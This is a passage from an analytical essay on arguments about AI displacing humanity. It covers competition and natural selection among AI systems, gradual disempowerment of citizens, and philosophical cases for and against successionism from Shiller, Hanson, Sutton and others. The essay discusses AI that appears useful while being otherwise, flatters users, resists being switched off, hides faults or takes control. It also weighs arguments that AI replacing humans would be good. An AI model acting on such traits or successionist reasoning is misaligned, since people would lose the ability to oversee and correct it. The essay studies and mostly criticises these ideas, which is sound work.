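Some readers of the essay thought that faster learning would not matter much. They believed the important difference between humans and chimpanzees is that humans accumulate culture and chimpanzees hardly do, so machines could only do faster what people already do. Another reader responded by imagining someone who is awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After a year, that person would have had 12 days to understand 12 months of changes, and would have little hope of influencing them.

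History also suggests that differences in speed and scale can be enough for one group to lose control of its future to another. The Europeans who conquered the Americas and Australia had no greater natural intelligence than the people already living there, and both sides had accumulated culture for thousands of years. But the Europeans had more of some kinds of knowledge, which had given them guns and ocean-going ships. They also brought diseases that caused a large share of the deaths, so culture does not fully explain the conquests.

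The reply from culture weakens the claim that a smarter individual will dominate, but it gives more reason to worry about a large population of machines. Even if each were no cleverer than a capable person, they might gain control if they pooled what they learned and people came to depend on the result. Whether they were smarter than people would matter less than how well they could share knowledge and whether people could still inspect and interrupt that sharing.

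People may also be giving up some of their share of culture. A neurologist who replied to Clint in Quillette's *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017) agreed that hostile robots were an unlikely danger, but feared that people who relied on computers to remember things would become worse at concentrating and thinking deeply. Some of the evidence was weak, such as brain scans that showed shrinkage in heavy internet users but did not establish that the internet caused it. The worry about skills is easier to support, because people who stop practising a skill usually get worse at it. If people stop teaching one another how to run a power grid because machines do it better, the knowledge may survive only in the machines, and then people could not safely turn them off.

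## Replacement through competition: the evolutionary and economic arguments, 2019–2026

In a 2019 Scientific American article, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that an intelligent machine wouldn't want to take over the world, because AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct. They thought that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, humans would still command the robots.

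Omohundro had already given one reason to doubt this, which is that survival helps with almost any goal. Since 2023, other writers have argued that competition could displace people even if no machine wants power and nobody decides to hand it over. Zador and LeCun had called job losses a more serious danger than a takeover, but in some of the newer arguments the takeover happens through job losses.

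### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems do go through natural selection, because companies and armies compete to use the best ones. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which don't mention genes or bodies:

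- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so Hendrycks expected many systems and not a single dominant one.
- **Retention.** Each generation resembles the one before. Developers modify their earlier systems, imitate their rivals' and reuse training data and methods.
- **Differences in fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Companies expand the products that sell and drop the rest.

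Web browsers meet all three conditions, although people make every decision about them. Internet Explorer once dominated the market, then lost its users to faster and safer browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying code as Google's Chrome.

Hendrycks also cited the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads. If copies are exactly like their originals, the equation reduces to

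Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W*.

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and *Z* and *W* are the averages of *z* and *w*. Cov is the covariance of *z* and *w*, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

Hendrycks imagined some companies telling their AI agents not to get caught breaking the law, while others tell theirs not to break it. Suppose a fifth of all agents have the looser rule (*z* = 1), and that they make more money, so companies make 1.5 copies of each for every copy of a strict agent. Their share rises from 20 to 27 percent in one generation and to 94 percent after ten. This can happen without any company wanting a lawless economy, as long as each keeps the agents that earn more.

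Hendrycks expected competition to favour several traits that are bad for people. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. If people reward a system for answers they believe, it may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. A system that has become part of a company's daily operations will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off.

He called such traits "selfish", meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, applies the word even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

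Evolution has produced generous animals too, but Hendrycks doubted that the usual causes of generosity would protect people. Animals help those who can return the favour, and humans might soon have nothing to offer. He pointed out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. In the standard rule, a gene for helping spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the benefit to the one that gets help and *c* is the cost to the helper. Machines would be related to each other and not to people, so this would if anything make them favour their own kind. Groups that cooperate can also beat groups that don't, but a team of AIs would keep humans on it only as long as they were useful.

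Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess computer Deep Blue followed in 1997. Developers later switched to neural networks, which perform far better but are much harder to understand. The switch shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up control, because a chess program nobody understands is not dangerous.

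### Dogs, cattle and airliners

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They objected that dog breeding, which Clint had also compared to AI development, meets those conditions too, yet most breeds are meek because breeders kill dogs that attack people or don't let those dogs reproduce.

They borrowed a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals are copied and how far success depends on their own features. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI is some way from the typical Darwinian case:

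- Animals inherit mostly from their parents. AI developers borrow from anyone, so the lines of descent get tangled.
- Biological evolution usually moves in small steps. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch.
- Nature selects blindly. People choose which AI systems to build and release, and they can look ahead.

Boudry and Friederich considered the last of these the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domestication means that the result depends on what the breeders want. They admitted that this doesn't make AI safe, because some people breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

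The Price equation fits their case as well as it fits Hendrycks's, because it doesn't determine which traits will succeed. If customers and regulators punish law-breaking so effectively that agents with the looser rule each leave half as many copies as agents with the strict one, the looser agents' share falls from 20 to 11 percent in one generation.

Boudry and Friederich argue that a competitive market would punish dangerous AI. Their best example is aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power.

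Airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to insist on safety, though, because their own lives are at risk. A company that uses a ruthless AI agent keeps the profits, while much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from it. Customers alone won't correct that, so the comparison depends heavily on regulators. Boudry and Friederich acknowledged that regulators have a harder job with AI, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand its workings less well. They replied that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a clever machine, unlike a dog, might hide its faults, which is also a problem for Clint's comparison.

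Boudry and Friederich considered that possibility. They argued that a machine would pretend to be docile only if it was already selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to prove. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks natural selection makes AI selfish, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, which requires no evolved instinct. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as outside the scope of their paper.

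Domestication is also slow to remove old instincts. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument published by Human Progress, Boudry noted that dogs still sometimes bite, and that cattle fight fiercely at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He wanted AI with no trace of self-preservation, like the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends cuts of its own meat to diners. AI has no wild ancestors, which should make this easier, but language models learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive.

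### What Hendrycks and his critics disagree about

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Hendrycks counted selective breeding as natural selection and called a trait selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense. Boudry and Friederich asked whether AI would care about its own survival regardless of what its designers wanted. An obedient program that puts a clerk out of work could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs, so both sides can be right about it.

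They also disagree about facts. Hendrycks expected competition to overwhelm developers' good intentions, while Boudry and Friederich expected buyers, testers and regulators to keep removing bad traits. Who is right depends on how easily people can detect those traits, who pays for the damage, and how long people control which systems spread. AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, but people still decide what to release.

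Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that the dangers he described would be real if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money. They added that very intelligent machines would probably plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. People would have lost control of that evolution in either case.

Boudry and Friederich are more convincing about selfish machines, since Lewontin's conditions alone don't make such machines likely. But Hendrycks also argued that competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines, because those who refused would fall behind. That argument works just as well if the machines are docile. Warwick had said much the same about arms races, and Farmer and Belin about commercial pressure.

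### A state that can do without its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the argument about handing over decisions without assuming that any machine seeks power. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship.
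3. Organizations that use the substitute will displace those that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, they will have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area make it harder to fix the others. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers, for example, can use their money to oppose laws that would protect workers.

Culture could change in a similar way. A society whose beliefs made its members sick or idle used to lose out to other societies, because it needed its members to work. If machines do the work, harmful beliefs can spread without that check.

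Replacement through competition could begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their output no longer reflects human values very well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

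To see how step 4 might work, imagine a country before and after AI takes over most of the work. The figures are invented.

| | People do most of the work | AI does most of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of government revenue from taxes on people's work | 80% | 5% |
| Share of a year's revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Extra output from spending $1 billion on schools and clinics | $4 billion | $0.4 billion |
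| Extra tax on that output, at 30% | $1.2 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Effect on the treasury | Gains $0.2 billion | Loses $0.88 billion |

When an economy needs educated workers, even a finance minister who cared nothing about children would pay for schools. Once machines do the work, children get schools only if the government cares about them or voters insist, and a rival country that spends the money on data centres instead will probably grow faster. Strikes also lose most of their force. If machines do the policing, a government that wants to put down a protest no longer has to worry about whether its officers will obey.

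Revenue isn't a government's only reason to support people. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who pay little tax on work, because pensioners vote and most people think they deserve the money. Elections could protect everybody else in the same way, as long as governments keep holding them. A government that cancelled elections today would face strikes and officials who refused to cooperate. Those threats are much weaker in the second column.

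Countries that live on oil are the closest real test of what happens when a state doesn't depend on its citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a good deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But their citizens have little say in government, so the comparison supports the fear that people would lose control more than the fear that they would starve. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work.

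That paper proposes that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, while they still have a reason to. The tax could replace the revenue lost when people stop earning wages, but the state would then depend on AI for its income, which is the situation the paper warns about. The tax would help more if the money went straight to citizens under rules that a later government could not easily change.

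### Would the owners keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, makes the most detailed case against the 2025 paper. It argues that when people stop earning wages, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could make more AIs so quickly that competition would push those wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Rich humans would still decide which films and ideas sell. Presidents and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would presumably listen to the answer.

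The essay's author therefore expects AI to concentrate power in a few hands, not to take it from everyone. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than every human losing power even though alignment has been solved. The author also thinks that failing to hand decisions to AI that is wiser than people and shares their goals might be a grave mistake.

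This is a strong reply to the claim that everybody would lose, though it offers little to people who own nothing. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control, machines would not have replaced humanity in the strict sense, but nearly all humans would have lost their say over the future.

Ownership is also only as secure as the institutions that enforce it. Russian landowners held valid deeds to their estates in 1917 and lost them in the revolution. One commenter on the essay *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that powerful AI that disliked the results of capitalism could simply replace it with a system that ignored human property. The AI would have to be disobedient to do this, so this part of the dispute depends on alignment. But obedience may not be enough if AI obeys organizations, because an AI that faithfully maximizes a company's growth is no safer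 for people than the company is.

The essay also includes its author's best attempt to defend the 2025 paper. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who use more AI get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, while more cautious people use less of it and lose ground. No human or machine is trying to seize power. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

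The essay's author thinks rival leaders could fairly easily agree to hold back and so prevent the worst, because there are few of them and they would deal with each other repeatedly. Whether rivals can hold back also came up at a July 2025 workshop, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied that under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, both can keep those protections.

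A simple repeated game, which is not Patell's own model, shows what such an agreement needs. Two states get 3 points each per round if both look after their citizens, and 1 each if both put the money into the race. If only one of them races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state that breaks the agreement gains 2 points once, then loses 2 points in every later round because the other side races too. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the agreement pays when

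*p* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

Trade disputes easily pass this test because there is nearly always another round, but a race to build superintelligence might not. If the first state to break the agreement would probably win for good, the others cannot credibly threaten to retaliate.

### Whether good values can compete

Joe Carlsmith spoke at the same workshop. In a longer version of his talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said that humans cannot compete as workers in the long run. But he distinguished people's labour from their values. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't do the guarding themselves, yet the guard's work still serves what they care about. AI could likewise do all the world's work for human ends.

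He then asked whether good values would survive competition even if AI did exactly what people wanted. He was fairly optimistic about contests that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races, because all the participants would prefer to stop. He worried more about values that win because they are bad.

Carlsmith thought the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, might well be false. The assumption is that a kind person competing with a paperclip maximizer can gather resources in the same way, then use them for something better. Carlsmith's main counterexample was an agent that wants only to grow and consume, which he compared to a locust. Nobody can make a deal with it to slow down, because it wants to race.

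Suppose a locust and a kinder rival start with equal resources that return 10 percent a year. The locust reinvests everything. The rival spends a tenth of its returns on things it values, so it grows at 9 percent. After 100 years the locust has about 2.5 times as much as the rival, and after 500 years nearly 100 times as much. The rival could reinvest everything too and enjoy its wealth later, but some things it values, such as feeding children, can't wait 500 years. The gap might not matter if defence is much easier than attack, since the rival could then keep what it has.

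The same calculation is a problem for the human owners in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If they live off their returns, their wealth will grow more slowly than that of any company, state or machine that reinvests everything, even if nobody takes their property.

Carlsmith suggested other disadvantages for good people, who might refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to ask whether they are making a mistake. The usual remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts or growing strong enough to threaten the rest. That would take an authority with enormous power, which might become a tyranny or halt progress. Carlsmith found such control frightening but still thought the best futures would need a good deal of it.

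He was unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would also be conscious. He thought the risk that competition would eliminate everything else was high enough to rule out letting it continue unchecked.

### People who fight back

The most recent of these replies, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised forecasts of gradual disempowerment for showing societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička pointed out that the forecasts include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. Real societies have strikes, political movements and backlashes. He borrowed an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether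 to walk through it.

He also argued that people respond to what they expect, not just to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail. In the same way, the belief that superintelligence is coming might cause social upheaval before any such machine exists, which is what he meant by a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition will make the slide look too smooth. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competitors will displace those who resist. That holds for a single company that refuses to automate, but not for a majority that changes the law for every company at once. Such a majority would have to act early, though, when the danger is easiest to dismiss. In the invented country above, a strike costs the government about sixteen times as much before AI takes over the work as afterwards. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect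 conflict, but not to expect the people resisting to win.

Expectations can weaken resistance too. By October 2026 the idea had reached CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quoted a researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". The next month, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her he would prefer a different outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now. In 2000, Lanier had warned about this kind of self-fulfilling belief.

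## Would it be good for AI to replace humanity?

Someone who expects competition to put AI in control of the world can still ask whether that would be good. *Alignment and succession*, an essay against successionism, points out that the term covers two beliefs. One is that AI should make the decisions that shape the future. The other is that a universe with only AIs in it could be as good as one with people, or better. A person can hold either belief without the other, since humans might live happily under AI rule, and AIs might have wonderful lives on a planet that humans still governed.

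### Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), made the most careful case for replacement. It runs as follows:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. They will be able to leave out the flaws that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
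3. So artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans, and use fewer resources.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Land, energy and materials are finite, so whatever supports humans cannot support the artificial creatures.
6. Humans could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to them would be low.
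7. So once such creatures are possible, people should bring about humanity's extinction and devote the world's resources to them.

In Shiller's proposal, people would raise artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the one before. He ruled out killing and coercion. He called replacement "the good and decent thing" to do, but left open whether it would be wrong to refuse.

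Shiller supported premise 4, the duty to benefit future generations, by comparing it with a duty not to harm them. Suppose a government keeps burning coal because it is cheap, and this makes life much worse in 2200. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2200 would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think it is wrong, which suggests that the welfare of future people matters, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller argued that if people must not choose a worse-off population for a small gain, it is hard to see why they may refuse to choose a better-off one to avoid a small sacrifice.

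This principle has consequences that few people would accept. If one of two neighbouring countries is much happier than the other and always will be, Premise 4 seems to imply that the less happy one should stop having children and leave its land to its neighbour, provided that nobody minds too much. Shiller could answer that better government would be a less drastic remedy, but the plan would be repugnant even if no other remedy existed. People have duties to whoever comes after them, but it doesn't follow that they should give up having descendants of their own whenever somebody else's would be happier.

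Premise 6's assumption of little harm is also doubtful. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard presented Robin Hanson with a scenario from another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, in which people learn that nobody will ever have another baby. Scheffler thought that much of what people do, from cancer research to writing novels, would then seem pointless to them. If he is right, the last humans might be miserable even with every comfort. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could carry on human projects and so make human lives more meaningful. That would help only people who regard the machines as their heirs rather than as strangers.

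It is also unclear whether humanity would ever die out voluntarily. If 99 percent of 8 billion people agreed to have no children, and the population descended from the other 80 million grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach 8 billion again after about 460 years. Extinction would therefore require either nearly everyone's agreement or the coercion that Shiller rejected.

Shiller answered several other objections. Some philosophers think that struggle and imperfection make a life better. He agreed that they might, but thought it very unlikely that humans happened to have just the right amount of misery, and said designers could give artificial creatures whatever failings were good for them. To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he replied that artificial creatures could add more, and that a few small human communities could remain for diversity's sake.

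Some people would rather improve humans than replace them. He replied that building good minds from scratch would probably be easier, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of farmland. Improving humans may not save the species either. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that many people who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

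### Adding up the welfare

A made-up example shows which assumptions matter most to an argument like Shiller's. Suppose 8 billion humans could live on Earth for another 1,000 years, and count each year of a human life as 1 unit of welfare. The total would be 8 trillion units. If the same resources could support 16 billion machines for 1,000 years, and each year of a machine's life were worth 2 units, the total would be 32 trillion, so the argument would strongly favor replacement.

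A machine that feels nothing adds nothing to the total. If *p* is the probability that the machines are conscious, their expected total is 32*p* trillion, which exceeds humanity's 8 trillion only when *p* is above 0.25. At *p* = 0.1, their expected total is 3.2 trillion.

If the machines begin by killing everyone, the comparison already includes the years of life their victims lose, but not the wrong of killing them. If the wrong of each killing is as bad as the loss of 1,000 good years, 8 billion killings subtract another 8 trillion units.

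| Trillions of units | Machines certainly conscious | One chance in ten that they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity continues | 8 | 8 |
| Machines replace humans peacefully | 32 | 3.2 |
| Machines kill everyone first | 24 | −4.8 |

With that penalty, the machines would need at least an even chance of being conscious for mass murder to score as high as letting humanity live. If they are certainly conscious, mass murder still scores three times as high. A penalty of more than 3,000 years per victim would reverse that result. But if the machines lasted 10,000 years, the penalty would have to exceed 39,000 years, and a long enough future would outweigh any fixed penalty.

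Most people who think murder is wrong in itself treat the ban on it as a limit on what anyone may do to raise the total, not as a large harm to be counted in it. On that view, no number of happy machines would justify the killing. Shiller's peaceful plan respects that limit, so the last row of the table is an objection to a violent takeover but not to his plan.

The figures also give a reason to wait. Suppose researchers could find out within 50 years whether the machines would be conscious, and people postponed the decision until then. If the machines would be conscious, the total would be 0.4 trillion units from humans and 30.4 trillion from machines. If not, humanity would continue and reach 8 trillion. With a one in ten chance of a conscious successor, the expected total from waiting is about 10.3 trillion, more than from replacing humanity now or never. Replacing humanity immediately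 has a higher expected total than waiting only if *p* is above about 0.87. The calculation leaves out the risk that a disaster destroys humanity in the meantime. However, waiting would still allow people to build a peaceful successor later, while human extinction would be hard to reverse.

How to add up welfare is controversial. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) contrasts totalism, on which every bit of welfare counts, with critical-level theories, on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. Suppose the machines' designers chose to create 100 billion minds with barely pleasant lives, each worth 0.5 units a year. A totalist would count 50 billion units a year, over six times humanity's 8 billion. If the critical level is 0.6, each of those lives makes the world slightly worse, and the machines' total is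 minus 10 billion units a year, compared with humanity's 3.2 billion. A future that is ideal according to one theory can therefore be a disaster according to another, which is a problem for any case for replacing humanity that relies on only one of them.

### A successor that feels nothing

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". In 1970, I. J. Good had already assigned such a world a value of zero.

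Shiller assumed that conscious machines are possible and defended this assumption only briefly. He wrote that machines could copy what neurons do, so they could probably act as humans do. People believe that other animals have experiences because the animals behave like humans for similar reasons, and he thought the same reasoning could apply to machines.

That reasoning is weaker for language models than for animals, because a language model learns from billions of sentences by people describing their feelings and could produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. A dog does not learn to yelp this way. The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks machines are unlikely to become conscious as AI is now developing, though it would be more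 plausible if they became more like brains or living things. Many philosophers disagree with him, and there is no accepted test that could show who is right.

Shiller called it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that anyone could ever know whether a machine was conscious, but he also thought the stance was precarious, because better science might remove the doubt. Science could also confirm the doubt, however, and by then it might be impossible to undo the replacement of humanity.

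The British cosmologist Martin Rees supports AI replacing humanity only if the AI is conscious. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview for his podcast on what should follow humanity, Faggella presents Rees's view that humans are a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. Consciousness is necessary, but it isn't enough, because a conscious machine could be miserable. If the 16 billion machines in the example suffered so much that each year of a machine's life was worth −1, replacing humanity with them would be worse than leaving the planet empty.

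### Whether it is a prejudice to prefer humans

Shiller compared attachment to the human species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species is usually called speciesism. It would be speciesist to ignore a conscious machine's pain because its brain was made of silicon.

But people who decline to create such machines are not ignoring anyone's interests, because beings who never exist have none, just as a couple who stop at two children do not wrong a third. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether some future beings might matter more than humans, just as most philosophers think humans matter more than frogs. If they did, people would have to treat them very well once they existed, but it would not follow that people must create them. People might reasonably avoid creating anything whose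 needs would override everyone else's.

A preference can also be partial without being a prejudice. Parents who would not swap their daughter for a happier child aren't claiming that she is superior. *Why I am not a successionist* applies this reasoning to the species, preferring a future with humanity's own descendants to one with AI successors, even if the descendants would spread more slowly and enjoy less total welfare. It imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The paper argues that the chimpanzees' own evolution into humans was a different kind of process, even if the llamas' world would be better.

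Not everyone has this attachment. One reader of *Alignment and succession* felt no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs, and expected neither to share his values. Partiality gives someone like him no reason to object to replacement. For other people it is a reason of limited weight, which might not justify preserving humanity if doing so caused terrible harm to other beings.

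The same essay defends the attachment with a story in which someone offers to replace a real forest with plastic plants that have more of every quality its visitors mention. The visitors refuse because they value the forest itself, not a list of its qualities. The reader who answered most thoroughly called this a caricature and described a forest he thought really would be better, with trees the size of redwoods, peaches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. He would gladly let it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them.

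This is a good answer to people who think nothing valuable should ever change. But even he would keep some of the old forests, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen gave one reason someone might want to. He thought that valuable things deserve protection because they already exist, and that anyone who would trade each of them for something slightly better doesn't understand what it is to value them.

Shiller could reply that his plan takes nothing from any existing person, because only future humans would be missing. But some existing things need new generations of people to last. A Welsh speaker may want Welsh to survive without believing it is the best possible language, and a long, comfortable life for that speaker would not be enough to keep it alive. If humanity is valuable in this way, replacing it is a loss even if every human dies content. It is hard to say how large that loss is, and a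 sum of welfare does not include it.

### Hanson on AIs as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole contrast between humanity's descendants and AI is a mistake. He made his argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a title that borrows Moravec's and Minsky's comparison with children:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and his or her descendants.
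2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
3. People are giving AIs their culture, including friendship, laughter, law and markets, and AIs will tend to pass it on when they build better AIs.
4. So AIs are "literally our descendants".
5. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones.
6. So people who fight AIs because they seem strange are making an evolutionary mistake.

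*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. Natural selection made parents protective because protective parents left more copies of their DNA. Someone who raises robots instead of children leaves no copies, even if the robots have human traits such as a sense of humor. Hanson can define "genes" broadly, but then he can't appeal to instincts that evolved to serve genes in the narrow sense.

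Even if accepting replacement by AI would be an evolutionary mistake, that would not settle whether it would be good. Natural selection can explain why people want certain things without showing that they ought to want them. Using contraception is also an evolutionary mistake, but few people who use it have any reason to regret it.

Hanson has a better argument about changing values. In a 2012 comment on an essay about the intelligence explosion, he treated the fear of AI as a case of older generations disliking the values of younger and more powerful ones. He reasoned that people accept that their biological descendants will have different values, so they should not object if AI's values differ too. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* retells an exchange in which a critic named Katja suggests that some core human values, such as happiness, have hardly changed. Hanson answers that the ancients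 cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that anthropology shows how easily human values change.

Human cultures vary a great deal, but human babies start with much the same brain, and a culture can last only if people born with that brain can live in it. An AI has no such limit. Genetic engineering may remove the limit for humans too, as Hanson might reply, but then people should worry about both kinds of change. If human values were going to drift until the future was worthless by present standards, people would have reason to steer them, and they should still care where AI's values end up.

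Hanson also accepts much more than most people would. In reply to questions published by Econlib (2016), he scored possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually go extinct, and 5 to one in which people reach the stage of "ems", copies of human brains running on computers. If biological humans died out a year after that, he lowered the score only to 4.9. But an em begins with a particular person's memories and character, so someone who agrees with Hanson about ems could still give a much lower score to a future with machines that were never human.

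### Why the doomsayers would welcome better minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are best known for predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but they do not object to artificial minds as such. Soares wrote in 2023 that he would count it as a win if strange minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky wrote that a machine could feel joy "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability", but they do not think present methods would produce such a machine.

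They argue that training does not determine what a mind will want later. Evolution selected humans for eating energy-rich food, but humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Likewise, an AI's makers might train it to be helpful, only to find that a more powerful version wants something only loosely connected with helping. Few of the things it might want would involve happy creatures of any kind.

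Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that this argument "proves too much". Human descendants will also change through selection and training, so by the same reasoning they would be joyless and kill anybody weaker. He doubted that joy is rare among possible minds, that training gives no evidence of what a mind will want later, and that people can influence AI only at the start.

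One of the book's authors replied that an engineer who understands a car engine can change it without breaking it, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Likewise, the author argued, creatures who enjoy life and understand what they are doing can create others who enjoy life, but they can't expect it to happen by accident. Hanson asked why people could make such careful changes to their biological descendants but not to AI.

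The two sides agree more than they seem to, since both would accept nonhuman successors, even very strange ones. They disagree about how common joy is among minds, on which nobody has good evidence, and about how well training can instil it. On training, Hanson is right that unpredictability alone does not distinguish AI from children. But parents start with a design that has produced people capable of joy for thousands of generations, while AI developers have no such design to start from.

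### Sutton and the inevitable

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that people should stop resisting. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He wants people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He set out his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and in a speech that the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) summarizes:

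1. Humanity has no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and create it.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.
5. So AI will inevitably succeed humanity.
6. So people should embrace it.

One objection to premise 4 is that chimpanzees don't rule leopards, and advisers are often cleverer than the leaders they serve. But if all four premises are true, they support the prediction in step 5 but not step 6. People look both ways before crossing the road even though they will die eventually. Similarly, even if machines are certain to take over, people may be able to affect whether it happens in ten years or ten thousand, and what the machines are like.

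Sutton therefore needs separate arguments for his claim that resistance is wrong, and he has two. One, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, is that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. If the machines have interests of their own, that is a serious point, but people could respect it by not building them, rather than by letting them replace humanity.

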